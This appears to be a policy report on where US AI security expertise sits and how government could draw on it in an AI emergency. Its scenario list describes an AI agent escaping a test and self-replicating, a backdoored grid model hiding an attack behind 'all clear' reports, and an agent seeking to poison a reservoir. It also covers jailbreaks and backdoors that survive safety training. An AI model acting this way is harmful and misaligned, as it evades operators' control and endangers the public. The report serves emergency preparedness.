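# Where AI security expertise sits, and what governments gain and risk by drawing on each source in an emergency

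## What an AI emergency demands and who could supply it

AI security expertise is technical skill in identifying, containing and repairing AI failures, attacks or misuse that threaten public safety or national security. Governments suddenly need a lot of it when an advanced AI system fails dangerously or someone uses one for a dangerous purpose. Most of the people who have it work outside government, for frontier developers (companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), universities, research centres under long-term government sponsorship and a handful of nonprofits. An agency that wants their help in an emergency has to borrow them from their employers, each of which brings its own delays, costs and interests.

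Researchers have studied the problem most closely in the United States. The United Kingdom is the obvious comparison, because a government body there, the AI Security Institute, routinely tests frontier models.

### Responding is a different job from testing

Much AI security work happens before anything goes wrong. Testers probe a new model for dangerous abilities, attack it to find its weaknesses (red-teaming) and watch for early warning signs. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, November 2025) distinguishes this routine work from crisis response, in which responders must find out why the system is malfunctioning, quickly work out what it can do so they can predict further attacks, contain it, and put in a fix that stops the harm.

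The skills needed to test AI systems and to respond to incidents overlap heavily. Someone who is good at tricking a model into bad behaviour is a good person to ask why it behaved badly in an incident. But testers choose the system and the schedule, while responders have to work on a system that other people depend on, possibly with an attacker still active.

American agencies have begun to write some of this down. On 16 October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the scheme, which runs from preparation and detection through response and recovery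 to reporting. The agencies also define a "control incident": an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. If an attacker planted the behaviour in the model, or fed it a malicious prompt, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and so as something other than a control incident. (Their full term is "SI control incident". President Trump has directed the executive branch to write "super intelligence" where it used to write AI, as MeriTalk's *Federal CISO* explains.)

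That distinction is reasonable in principle, but in the first hours of an emergency nobody may know which case applies, and the experts' first task is to find out.

### The surge report and its eight kinds of expert

Joe O'Brien, Zoe Williams and their co-authors conclude that the US government could not currently surge such experts, that is, bring them in from outside within days or weeks for a short period of service. The government has too few specialists of its own, and hiring and clearing outsiders usually takes months. O'Brien and Williams are at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and their co-authors are at Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI.

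To find out where the talent works, they interviewed current and former US officials, consulted experts outside government and read public information about the AI workforce. They counted only US citizens, because classified work normally requires a security clearance and a clearance normally requires citizenship. This leaves out a large share of the AI experts who live and work in America. Even for citizens, they call their estimate of the talent outside government a best guess.

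Their typology of talent is more useful than the map for seeing what an emergency demands. The main text lists eight categories, and the tasks here are examples of what people in each would do.

| Category | Example of a task in an emergency |
|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Examine a model's internal workings to learn why it ignored a rule it was trained to follow |
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Test how much a stolen model would help someone build a biological weapon |
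| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Find and break a loop in which several AI agents keep setting one another off |
| Engineering, hardware implementation and monitoring | Roll a deployed model back to an earlier version, or shut down the chips it runs on |
| Adversarial defence | Remove a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model |
| Application-layer security and abuse prevention | Block a jailbreak, a form of words that gets a model past its safeguards, once it starts to circulate |
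| Data integrity and forensics | Trace a contaminated batch of training data to its origin |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Check the controls around a repaired model against NIST's standards |

### Seven emergencies

O'Brien and colleagues describe seven crises they think plausible within two to five years. Two concern defence, two cyber operations, and three involve biological or chemical weapons.

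1. A company releases a model that pieces public information together into classified facts, such as the gaps in American satellite coverage. A user discovers this and posts about it.
2. A classified military warning system starts raising threat levels on bad data. It sends them to senior decision-makers as though human analysts had already checked them.
3. An AI system in critical infrastructure turns out to carry a hidden behaviour that a hostile state planted. The operators cannot simply switch it off, because essential services run on it.
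4. An espionage agent that US intelligence built for its own use breaks out of a test, copies itself across networks and goes looking for computing power in several countries.
5. Hackers steal the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of a system with strong biological design abilities, and give them away online.
6. Someone jailbreaks a commercial model, uses it to make an existing pathogen deadlier and more contagious, and releases the result.
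7. A drug company's AI agent designs a long-lasting poison, tries to order it from outside suppliers and looks online for people to tip it into a reservoir. An employee notices the strange purchases.

The authors chose the seven cases from practitioners' suggestions using three tests: the crisis had to be plausible in the time frame, it had to fall clearly to the federal government, and AI specialists had to be able to add substantial value beyond what existing responders can do. Because the last test excluded emergencies that didn't need AI specialists, the cases show what the specialists would be doing but not how often an AI emergency would need them. The authors attach no probabilities to the cases and expect real emergencies to look different.

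Each of the seven scenarios lists the talent it would take. Model evaluation is on all seven lists, foundational research is on six, and multi-agent safety, engineering and hardware, adversarial defence, and data forensics are on four each. Governance is on one. Application-layer security is on none, which is odd because the sixth scenario starts with a jailbreak and resisting jailbreaks is that category's speciality. The appendix also has a ninth category, security engineering, which covers work such as protecting data centres and storing weights safely. The main text omits it and no scenario lists it, although the fifth scenario is a theft of weights. An agency that recruited straight from these lists would be short of fairly ordinary security people.

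### A suspected backdoor in the power grid

The third scenario, one of two that O'Brien and colleagues develop at length, concerns the American power grid. Regional transmission organisations are independent nonprofits that each operate the high-voltage network of one area. In the scenario, a consortium of them has installed a purpose-built frontier model that scans for cyberthreats and defends the grid on its own. The model does well in testing and in its first period of use.

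Then operators in several parts of the country see small fluctuations in power flow that they cannot explain. The fluctuations become more frequent, but the system keeps reporting that all is clear. The operators also notice that the system no longer flags a certain kind of probe against industrial control systems, which it used to catch regularly. A week earlier, a foreign adversary with a record of building cyberweapons invaded a US ally. The grid's cybersecurity team searches for a breach or malware and finds neither. It starts to suspect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that tests miss because it stays dormant until a particular signal switches it on.

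The operators now have two bad choices. If they leave the system running, it may be helping the attackers and hiding how far they have got. If they take it offline, each organisation falls back on its own older tools, and the consortium loses its automated detection and its shared view of the grid just when an attack may be under way. A mistake could do great harm. During Winter Storm Uri in 2021, damage to the energy grid led to more than 200 deaths and tens of billions of dollars in costs.

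At this point the federal government forms a task force and quickly brings in AI experts. The paper lists the skills needed for the scenario as a whole, and they match the tasks roughly as follows. Model evaluators start with the system logs and the pattern of the model's decisions, looking for signs of manipulation and ruling out more ordinary explanations such as a disloyal insider. Data forensics specialists trace the model's training and installation to find where someone could have tampered with it. Foundational researchers look inside the model for the backdoor while red-teamers feed it inputs that might set it off, and together they try to work out what triggers it and how far it reaches. Specialists in adversarial defence turn the findings into signatures that other infrastructure operators can use to check their own systems.

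These measures might still not remove the backdoor completely. The scenario draws on research at Anthropic into planted behaviours that survive safety training, so there is some evidence for this concern. Engineers therefore build a manual override and a kill switch, and plan with the operators and the developer to replace the whole system while keeping the power on. Multi-agent specialists are also on the list, although the scenario involves only one AI system and gives them no obvious role.

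None of these people could tell whether a given fluctuation in power flow is about to destroy a transformer, so the task force also needs grid operators and control-system engineers. It needs conventional cyber defenders, investigators and emergency managers as well. Officials said such a body would probably include the FBI, the Department of Energy, CISA, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the energy regulators and the intelligence community's coordinating office, along with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is the government's AI evaluation team at NIST and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

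These groups also have trouble understanding one another. Interviewees said that people with first-rate knowledge of both AI and another field are very rare, and that specialists usually need longer to develop a common technical language than a crisis lasts.

The agencies' new definition is also hard to apply to this case. The behaviour is a cyberattack and not a control incident if the hostile state planted it, but it may be a control incident if the model drifted. The operators see the same "all clear" either way, so they can't use it to tell which happened.

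### Borrowing experts or employing them

O'Brien and colleagues give four reasons for surging specialists in an emergency instead of hiring them permanently. First, keeping hundreds of them on competitive salaries would cost more than federal budgets could bear. Existing pay ceilings would probably rule it out anyway, since top researchers at frontier companies can earn seven or even eight figures a year and federal employees are limited to six. Second, AI changes so fast that the people with the most current knowledge are those working on the newest systems, most of whom are outside government. Third, surging lets the government call on different skills as threats change, while permanent posts would commit it to the skills it now expects to need. Fourth, permanent hiring is slow, while a surge can be quick if someone has prepared for it.

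The point about fresh knowledge seems the strongest of these, because a researcher who left a frontier developer three years ago knows systems that are three years old. The point about speed is the weakest, because outside experts can start quickly only if agencies have prepared in advance. According to the paper, even the government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months, whereas a permanent employee is available on the first morning. This shows that agencies should vet people before the emergency, as they would under the paper's main proposal, a standing reserve of cleared experts.

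Much of the case for permanent staff comes from the same report. Temporary staff struggle to run projects or lead teams, so the report suggests training established employees for those roles. Newcomers need building passes, computers and accounts, which normally take a few weeks, and many will not know the chain of command. The report also cites warnings from former officials that civilian reserves are especially prone to coordination failure, with experts from different institutions unsure who is in charge. If the outsiders are contractors, the agency needs enough expertise of its own to supervise them.

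Governments also need to notice the emergency. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends a permanent emergency unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers, backed by written plans and regular drills. In one of its scenarios, an AI company is losing control of a system that speeds up its own research. Some employees are worried enough to tell the government, but they do not know whom to contact. A surge would not help there, because nobody who could order one would know about the problem. Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, said in October 2026 that agencies will not be able to pivot quickly once something has happened, MeriTalk reported.

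O'Brien and colleagues call permanent capacity important but set it aside, partly because they expected that a government intent on shrinking its workforce would not hire. The politics may be changing. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for the government to start rebuilding its own expertise now. On 2 December 2026, a Democratic staff director in the House of Representatives said that the incoming majority would try to reverse cuts to agencies and speed up the hiring of cybersecurity staff, according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*. A day later, Wolfram (2026) reported in *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* that the administration had accidentally revealed its plans for an AI emergency service, though this is a single report from a small outlet.

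The four reasons are arguments against employing a permanent staff of hundreds on market pay, but not against employing a few dozen people who know the agencies, can recognise an AI emergency when it starts and can decide whom to call. Without them, nobody in government would be ready to receive a surge of outside help. Insiders will mostly lack close knowledge of the particular model that has gone wrong, so the government has to find that elsewhere.

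### Five places to look

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that none of the five sectors, which include the government itself, has both the full range of skills and people the government can easily reach.

- Government has small expert teams, at CAISI, the national laboratories and the defence and intelligence agencies among others, whose members already know how the state works.
- Frontier developers employ hundreds of researchers with hands-on experience of the most advanced systems, and they have commercial interests in how an emergency turns out.
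- Federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), such as MITRE and the RAND Corporation, are bodies that a nonprofit, university or company runs under long-term sponsorship by a US agency, and many of their staff already hold clearances.
- Universities have deep theoretical knowledge and many researchers without company shares, but little practice at working to an emergency's clock.
- Nonprofit research organisations such as Redwood Research and METR, along with researchers who work independently, offer rare specialised skills and a public-interest outlook in small numbers.

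## How many specialists there are and where they work

Nobody knows how many AI security experts there are in the United States, but most of them very probably work outside government. Expert opinion, headcounts and the careers of new graduates all support this. The evidence is much weaker on how those outside government are divided between companies, universities and nonprofits, which an official deciding whom to call would want to know.

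### Asking people who should know

O'Brien and colleagues say the "vast majority" of American AI security talent works outside government and the private sector has the most, but they give no percentage for either claim. One interviewee thought the national laboratories, the Department of Energy's large research centres, have more AI expertise than people generally realise. But officials mostly know about their own agencies, and the interviews also suggested that agencies often cannot see one another's technical capabilities.

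*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, also places most technical expertise in advanced AI in a handful of companies. It supports this with figures on investment and computing power, such as the $109.1 billion of American private investment in AI in 2024 and the almost 94% of computing power in the United States that private owners hold. It's reasonable to expect the people who understand the systems to work where the systems are, but these figures don't count people. Joe O'Brien also commented on drafts of this second report, so the two reports are not fully independent and amount to one informed judgement shared by two groups.

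### Counting heads at safety organisations

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the nearest thing to a census. In September 2025 it estimated that there were about 600 full-time equivalents worldwide in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The figures come from finding organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visiting their websites and estimating how many people at each work on safety.

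The post doesn't add up its figures by sector, but it lists every organisation, so anyone can. Leaving out three groups that have closed, the technical list comes to 604 people, who divide roughly like this:

| Employer | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits, start-ups, training programmes and independent researchers | 332 | 55% |
| University groups | 131 | 22% |
| Frontier developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta) | 90 | 15% |
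| Government bodies (both British) | 51 | 8% |

The UK AI Security Institute accounts for 50 of the 51 government staff. The technical list includes no US government body. CAISI appears only on the non-technical list, with 10 people, although O'Brien and colleagues say it has slightly over 20 staff, including specialists in machine learning, cybersecurity and biosecurity.

The figures for companies look far too low. The list gives OpenAI 15 technical safety staff, half as many as the nonprofit METR, but O'Brien and colleagues put the number of researchers at frontier developers in the hundreds. If, for illustration, the four companies had 300 safety researchers between them, their share of the total would rise from 15% to 37%.

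Commenters on the post found both undercounts and overcounts. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI said that it had about 18 technical staff, where the list gave 10. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 people on the non-technical list, thought that only about a quarter of its work was relevant. The most important objection, which the author accepted, was that the post counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, while plenty of people do the same work in ordinary computer science departments or corporate security teams.

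Neither list includes MITRE, RAND, the national laboratories or the National Security Agency (NSA). The count therefore also misses many of the people most likely to have security clearances already, which matters a lot in an emergency. It is a decent guide only to the nonprofits.

### Papers favour the universities

Publications give a different ranking, with universities ahead of companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers used an AI model to pick out the papers on safety and reliability. The universities had 795 and the companies 383, so about two-thirds were academic. The universities still led by 438 to 255 when the researchers divided credit for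 each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors.

If citations are a fair measure, the companies' work has more influence than the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI research, the companies' papers average about 78 citations each, compared with about 22 for the universities' papers.

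The study can't be used to test the claim about government, because it includes no government or nonprofit authors. Even for companies and universities, it measures publishing, which is only loosely related to being useful in an emergency. Academics have to publish to keep their jobs, while an engineer who spends the year stopping people from abusing a deployed model may publish nothing. Strauss and colleagues also note that companies increasingly keep their findings to themselves. Their definition includes research on bias and unreliable answers, and people who specialize in those subjects might be of little help if a model were stolen.

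Other publication counts vary widely with how the subject is defined. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, found 2,328 safety papers at machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, counts more broadly. Its *AI safety* page reports 11,829 articles with at least one American author for 2019 to 2024 alone. Counts like these are not a sound basis for estimating the number of experts.

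### Where new doctorates go

Data on PhD graduates do include government, and few graduates go there. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces the most recent figures, from a survey of doctoral departments in the United States and Canada. Of the new AI PhDs in 2024, 62.75% (288 people) went into industry, 31.59% (145) stayed in academia and 1.96% (9) went to government.

Government's share in 2024 was an improvement on 2021, when it was 0.7%. The annual figures add up to fewer than 80 new AI PhDs entering government from 2010 to 2024, out of about 3,400 who went to one of the three sectors.

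The survey also found that the number of new AI PhDs rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, with almost all the growth going to academia. Industry hired 280 of them in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number staying at universities rose from 79 to 145. This is mildly good news for emergency planning, because more young specialists now have no shares in an AI company.

These figures cover all AI PhDs, most of whom don't work on security. They record only first jobs, so they leave out anyone who joins government after a career in industry. They also leave out people without doctorates, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that some good independent researchers in this field have only a bachelor's degree. Still, if government were building up a large stock of AI specialists, more than nine new PhDs a year would probably be joining it.

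Job data should be better than any of this because they would cover people already in work, but they barely exist for the federal government. The National Science Foundation (NSF, 2024) said that authoritative figures would have to wait until agencies had coded AI roles into their personnel systems. Online profiles could substitute for job data in the private sector, but they record the skills that people choose to advertise. Stanford HAI reports that in most countries AI literacy has grown faster than engineering skills on these profiles, so a search for "AI skills" will increasingly pick up people who only use the tools.

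### Narrow and broad definitions

The number of experts within government depends almost entirely on how "expert" is defined. A narrow definition covers people who work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and on model evaluation. A broad one adds the much larger number of people who deal with AI in other jobs, including cybersecurity staff.

The narrow count is the 604 people on the technical safety list, minus the 51 who work for British government bodies, plus CAISI's staff of slightly over 20. The US government employs about 4% of that total. Many of the others work abroad, at Cambridge or Peking University for instance. If only half of the others were in the United States, the government's share of US-based specialists would be about 7%.

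NSF estimated that at least 10,000 federal staff, both technical and non-technical, work with AI or have specific AI skills. The estimate relies on approximations and several assumptions. There is no matching count outside government, but graduation figures give some idea of the scale. According to Stanford HAI, American universities awarded about 95,000 master's degrees in AI-related software subjects in 2024, and a third of the graduates, about 31,000 people, were US residents.

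| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Staff of organisations devoted to AI safety and evaluation | Anyone who works with AI or has AI skills |
| US government | Slightly over 20 | At least 10,000 |
| Outside US government | About 550 worldwide | About 31,000 from one year's master's graduates |
| Government's share | About 4% | About a quarter, and probably far less |

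The broad comparison overstates the government's share of AI expertise because it sets the whole federal AI workforce against a single year's graduates. Some of those graduates won't work in AI and a few will join the government, but the comparison leaves out graduates from many other years. Most of the expertise is therefore outside government under either definition, although the broad one counts about 500 times as many people inside.

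Comparing the 10,000 federal staff with the 550 specialists would wrongly suggest that the government employs 95% of the experts.

Neither definition suits an emergency very well. An alignment researcher may never have dealt with a live intruder, and most of the 10,000 could not find a backdoor in a model. Cybersecurity staff who understand AI systems fall between the two definitions. They are probably the most useful group to count, but no count exists. O'Brien and colleagues' interviewees thought that the government had plenty of good cyber specialists but few who also knew AI. Outside government, such people work for firms like CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as well as for frontier developers. If one in ten of the 10,000 federal staff did security work, that would be 1,000 people, or nearly fifty times CAISI's staff. The one in ten is a guess, but it is a reason to look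 for these people inside government before assuming that all the help must come from outside.

### Pay

The pay gap is widest at the top. Frontier developers offer seven- and eight-figure packages, while base pay on the ordinary federal scale stopped at about $163,000 in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues add that federal pay for technical specialists also lags well behind private offers at lower levels, and that the gap widens with seniority. Their source for this is Booz Allen, a contractor that recruits AI staff itself and so has an interest in the comparison.

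They give no salary figures for the other sectors. Early-stage start-ups usually pay less than frontier developers and large technology companies, but often make up for it with shares. Nonprofit staff expect lower pay on average. Most doctoral students and junior researchers at universities don't yet have "golden handcuffs", meaning a pay package they would lose by leaving.

The pay gap helps explain why so few experts work in government permanently, but it is a smaller obstacle to a month's service. A researcher on $1 million a year who spent a month on the top federal base rate would give up about $70,000, which someone with that income could probably afford in a national emergency. Over a career, the same gap would cost many millions. A researcher earning $10 million or more a year would lose several hundred thousand dollars or more in a month, unless their employer kept paying them.

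### Citizenship

Citizenship is a harder limit, because non-citizens cannot get a clearance. The best-known figure is that 59% of AI-related doctorates from American universities in 2022 went to people who were not US citizens. *The United States Should Retain International Graduates to Meet Demand* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, takes the number from the president's Council of Economic Advisers. The council's own summary, in the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), gives a lower figure, "nearly half" of PhD graduates. The summary includes no dates for that figure, and ITIF reports that the share has been above 50% since 2003.

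Stanford HAI has newer data and uses the council's list of subjects. In 2024, 55% of PhD graduates in AI-related software subjects and 56% in hardware subjects were not US residents. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 59%, because they count green-card holders as residents even though they are not citizens. The share of non-citizens in 2024 was therefore at least 55% and probably higher. Stanford HAI expects fewer foreign graduates in the coming years because the government has been revoking student visas and discouraging international enrolment. That would raise the proportion of graduates who are citizens without increasing their number.

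Many immigrants become citizens, and a naturalised citizen can hold a security clearance, but commentators often confuse citizenship with place of birth. O'Brien and colleagues cite IFP's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) to say that most people in the United States with an AI doctorate are foreign-born, and conclude that the talent pool is "largely ineligible" for classified emergencies. The birthplace figure doesn't establish that. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI* (2025) reports that only 31% of AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were from the United States. This figure also describes where people came from, and some of the other 69% will have been American citizens by then.

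The graduation figures, by contrast, describe people at the start of their careers, some of whom will go home or later become citizens. The share of non-citizens among experienced AI security specialists could therefore be well below 55%, but none of these sources measures it.

The citizenship rule affects some sectors more than others. According to O'Brien and colleagues, many frontier researchers are foreign nationals. Large technology companies tend to have a higher proportion of citizens, particularly in security roles that involve government contracts. Nonprofits may also have more citizens, partly because poorer organisations find it harder to sponsor visas. FFRDC staff are much more likely than company staff to be citizens with clearances. This evidence is qualitative, but it suggests that the rule excludes the largest share of experts in the sector that has the most of them.

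Citizenship does not explain the government's poor recruitment, however. About 460 new AI PhDs reported what they did next in 2024, and government hired nine of them. If 45% were residents, as in the wider group of software subjects, roughly 200 were plausible candidates for American government work. This estimate is rough because the survey includes Canada and some of the residents were not citizens, but those details are far too small to explain the gap.

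### People nobody can count

Classified agencies don't publish how many AI specialists they employ. O'Brien and colleagues could not estimate the number at the NSA, which runs an AI Security Center and is one of the most capable cyber organisations in the world. They also found no comprehensive government database of AI security professionals with clearances. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the Department of Defense struggled to identify its own AI workforce, and a 2021 Georgetown University study reported that inconsistent job classification made AI talent there hard to find.

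Companies keep quiet about how many people work on a problem because competitors can use the number to infer what a company plans to sell, and it may also reveal something about the company's security. Some people keep unofficial lists of researchers, but these go out of date from one quarter to the next as people change jobs, finish doctorates and found new organisations.

Counting any hidden government staff would raise the government's share, while counting any hidden company staff would lower it. On the narrow definition, about 530 unreported specialists in the classified agencies and national laboratories would match the 550 outside government, which is conceivable for organisations of their size. But the 550 leaves out most of the hundreds of researchers whom frontier developers are said to employ, so the number needed to match must be a good deal higher. The interviewees described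 shortages, and fewer than 80 new AI PhDs entered government over fifteen years. Agencies could have trained hundreds of specialists from other backgrounds without outsiders noticing, but that seems unlikely.

Only the government can check how many AI security experts it has. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that each agency begin by listing its own, with their clearances and specialities. In an emergency, an official who had that list would at least know which skills to look for outside government.

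## Expertise inside government

The US government's own AI security specialists work in several small teams, each suited to a different part of an emergency. They are the only experts who can start work without being hired, signing a contract or getting a new clearance, so the first few days of a response will depend largely on them.

### What CAISI could do

CAISI is the closest thing the government has to a general AI emergency team, although its job is testing. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shifted its focus towards national security and foreign AI. One person O'Brien and colleagues interviewed considered it the government's leading group for assessing AI systems.

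Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measure what models can do in hacking, chemistry and biology. They also attack AI agents to find weaknesses, study whether backdoors can be detected, and compare American models with Chinese ones. According to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025, the centre is the industry's main contact in government for testing frontier models. It also has seventeen assignments under the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025.

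Some of its tools would be useful in an emergency. NIST (2026) described two of them in March. One is a replica of Google's office software, filled with thousands of realistic files, in which staff can test whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent. The other generates attacks automatically by trying many, keeping the ones that work best, varying them and trying again. The effort it takes to break a model shows how robust it is. Standard security benchmarks often make models look safer than they are, because real attackers adapt.

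CAISI can also test models that the public can't yet use. In March 2026 it had agreements with three frontier developers. These agreements give its staff access to models before and after release and let both sides share results in confidence. The developers also waive their terms of service so staff can jailbreak the models and probe them for security flaws. By July, Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* listed five companies that work with the centre: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI.

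On the first day of an emergency, CAISI could call its contacts at the developer, get access to the model under an existing agreement and start trying to reproduce the failure. It could also bring in specialists from other agencies through a taskforce it chairs on AI and national security, whose members include the NSA, the Pentagon, the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. It could test a model whose weights are public without an agreement, as it has done with China's DeepSeek models. But its agreements with developers are voluntary, and a developer that has not signed one, or does not want to cooperate, could delay CAISI's access.

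The bigger limit is CAISI's size. It had slightly over 20 staff in November 2025. A year later the Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), called it "tiny" and reported departures, but gave no new total. If a team of 21 worked round the clock in three shifts, seven people would be on duty at a time, some of them not technical, and nobody would be free for a second incident.

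### CAISI's budget

Published figures for CAISI's annual budget range from $10 million to about $100 million because some are for its current funding and others are estimates of what it might need. Most come from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, which covers a July 2026 congressional hearing, and a costing by the think tank IFP.

| Annual amount | What it is | Source |
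|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Money CAISI received in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two years before | FedScoop |
| $15 million | The same $10 million, plus half of a $10 million loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026 | IFP |
| $20 million | Funding in a House bill that would make CAISI permanent | FedScoop |
| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal 2027 | IFP |
| $84 million | Estimated cost of carrying out all of CAISI's assignments on AI readiness | IFP |
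| About $100 million | Estimate by the House bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte | FedScoop |

The $10 million and $15 million figures are therefore for the same year, without and with the loan. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal government technology, and covered only those two fiscal years. In November 2026 the Associated Press again reported the centre's allocation as $10 million.

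The budget explains the headcount fairly well. IFP assumes that a technical employee with a salary of $195,200 costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million pays for 28 people and leaves almost nothing for computing or contractors.

The two highest figures are less reliable. IFP built its $84 million from staff, computing and contracting costs, but it is campaigning for CAISI to get more money. Obernolte's figure is a rough judgement. He proposed an amendment to raise the bill's funding to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

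The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* is more relevant to emergencies than either estimate, because it prices an enlarged CAISI whose director could send urgent warnings directly to the president. This version would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Part of the set-up money would pay for a computing site secure enough to hold a frontier model's weights. According to the memo, the risk of theft would otherwise be too high for CAISI to keep a copy of the model. Without such a site, CAISI staff who needed to look inside a model in an emergency would probably have to work at the developer's premises or a national laboratory.

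### The national laboratories

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, nearly all of them FFRDCs, have classified facilities, some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and scientists who understand weapons, all of which CAISI lacks. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia work on nuclear weapons and also have deep knowledge of chemical and biological ones. If hackers publicly released a model with strong biological design abilities, an AI evaluator could show that it produces detailed instructions, but the government would also need people who can judge whether the instructions would work, and the laboratories have them.

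The U.S. national labs also have experience running commercial models on sensitive work. Los Alamos uses OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, and Sandia is developing AI for threat detection and decision support in nuclear command and control, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. The Sandia researchers would be obvious people to call if a military warning system started raising threat levels because of bad data.

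CSIS also describes a risk in putting frontier AI next to nuclear research. A spy who broke in to steal a company's model might appear to be scouting nuclear systems, and the United States might retaliate much more strongly than it would against ordinary commercial espionage. An emergency could increase that danger, because a laboratory might have to take in a model that a hostile state was still trying to access.

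### The NSA, DARPA and IARPA

The NSA is the agency most likely to know whether a foreign government is behind an incident. It collects signals intelligence and defends classified and military networks. Its AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations and with defence contractors on security. In the power-grid scenario, the NSA might intercept the adversary's communications about a planted backdoor before anyone found it in the model.

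A June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI and national security (NSPM-11) expands the centre's work with companies. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* explains that the centre is to build partnerships with willing developers, which could include joint red-teaming, help with vetting staff and stronger security for data centres. These partnerships would save time in an emergency, but a frontier developer's employees may hesitate to give an intelligence agency access to their systems.

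DARPA and IARPA, the research agencies for defence and for intelligence, mostly fund outside research, so they would not be much use as responders, but some of that research is directly relevant. IARPA's TrojAI programme on backdoors in AI models was due to finish in 2025, and DARPA's SABER programme assesses the security of AI systems on the battlefield. On the first day of an emergency, the agencies' programme managers could probably help most by supplying detection tools and the names of the researchers who built them.

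### CISA

CISA has the widest reach of these agencies. It runs cyber defence for most of the civilian government and coordinates security guidance for 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, such as energy. On the first day of an emergency, it could order civilian agencies to disconnect a dangerous system. It could also tell private operators what to look for, but it can't compel most of them to act.

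CISA's capacity has fallen, however. According to Horizon, the agency lost about a third of its staff in the year to June 2026 and was on its third acting director. IFP reported that CISA still could not use Claude Mythos, a model that could carry out large cyberattacks with little human help, weeks after Anthropic released it. Without access, CISA was badly placed to warn others about the model.

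### The division of responsibility since June 2026

Mythos also led the White House to redistribute the work. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 divides responsibility for AI security like this:

- The Treasury, the NSA and CISA design classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They had 60 days to do it, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.
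- The director of the NSA decides which models have reached that level.
- The Treasury leads a clearinghouse that will work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software vulnerabilities and decide which to patch first.
- CISA issues binding directives to speed up civilian agencies' cyber defences, and helps infrastructure operators get defensive tools.
- NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role, on the tests and on a voluntary scheme for sharing models with the government before release.

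The companion memorandum assigns the Energy Department to help plan secure computing and an AI "test range", but does not mention the Commerce Department, which houses NIST and CAISI. This division of labour is odd because the Treasury had very little to do with AI policy six months earlier, while CAISI already had the testing agreements and the specialists. OpenAI, among others, argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations. Horizon noted that Commerce regained some of its importance within weeks, so the order is a poor guide to who has influence.

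None of these assignments is to lead the response when an AI system fails, which is the more important problem for emergency planning. The assignments mostly concern cyber defence and testing before release. Three of the seven scenarios in the surge report involve biological or chemical weapons, and the order does little to settle who would handle them.

In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, which may settle it. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force"*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that under its charter the group will review how the government learns about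 breaches and other incidents and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response. The group's report is due within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027.

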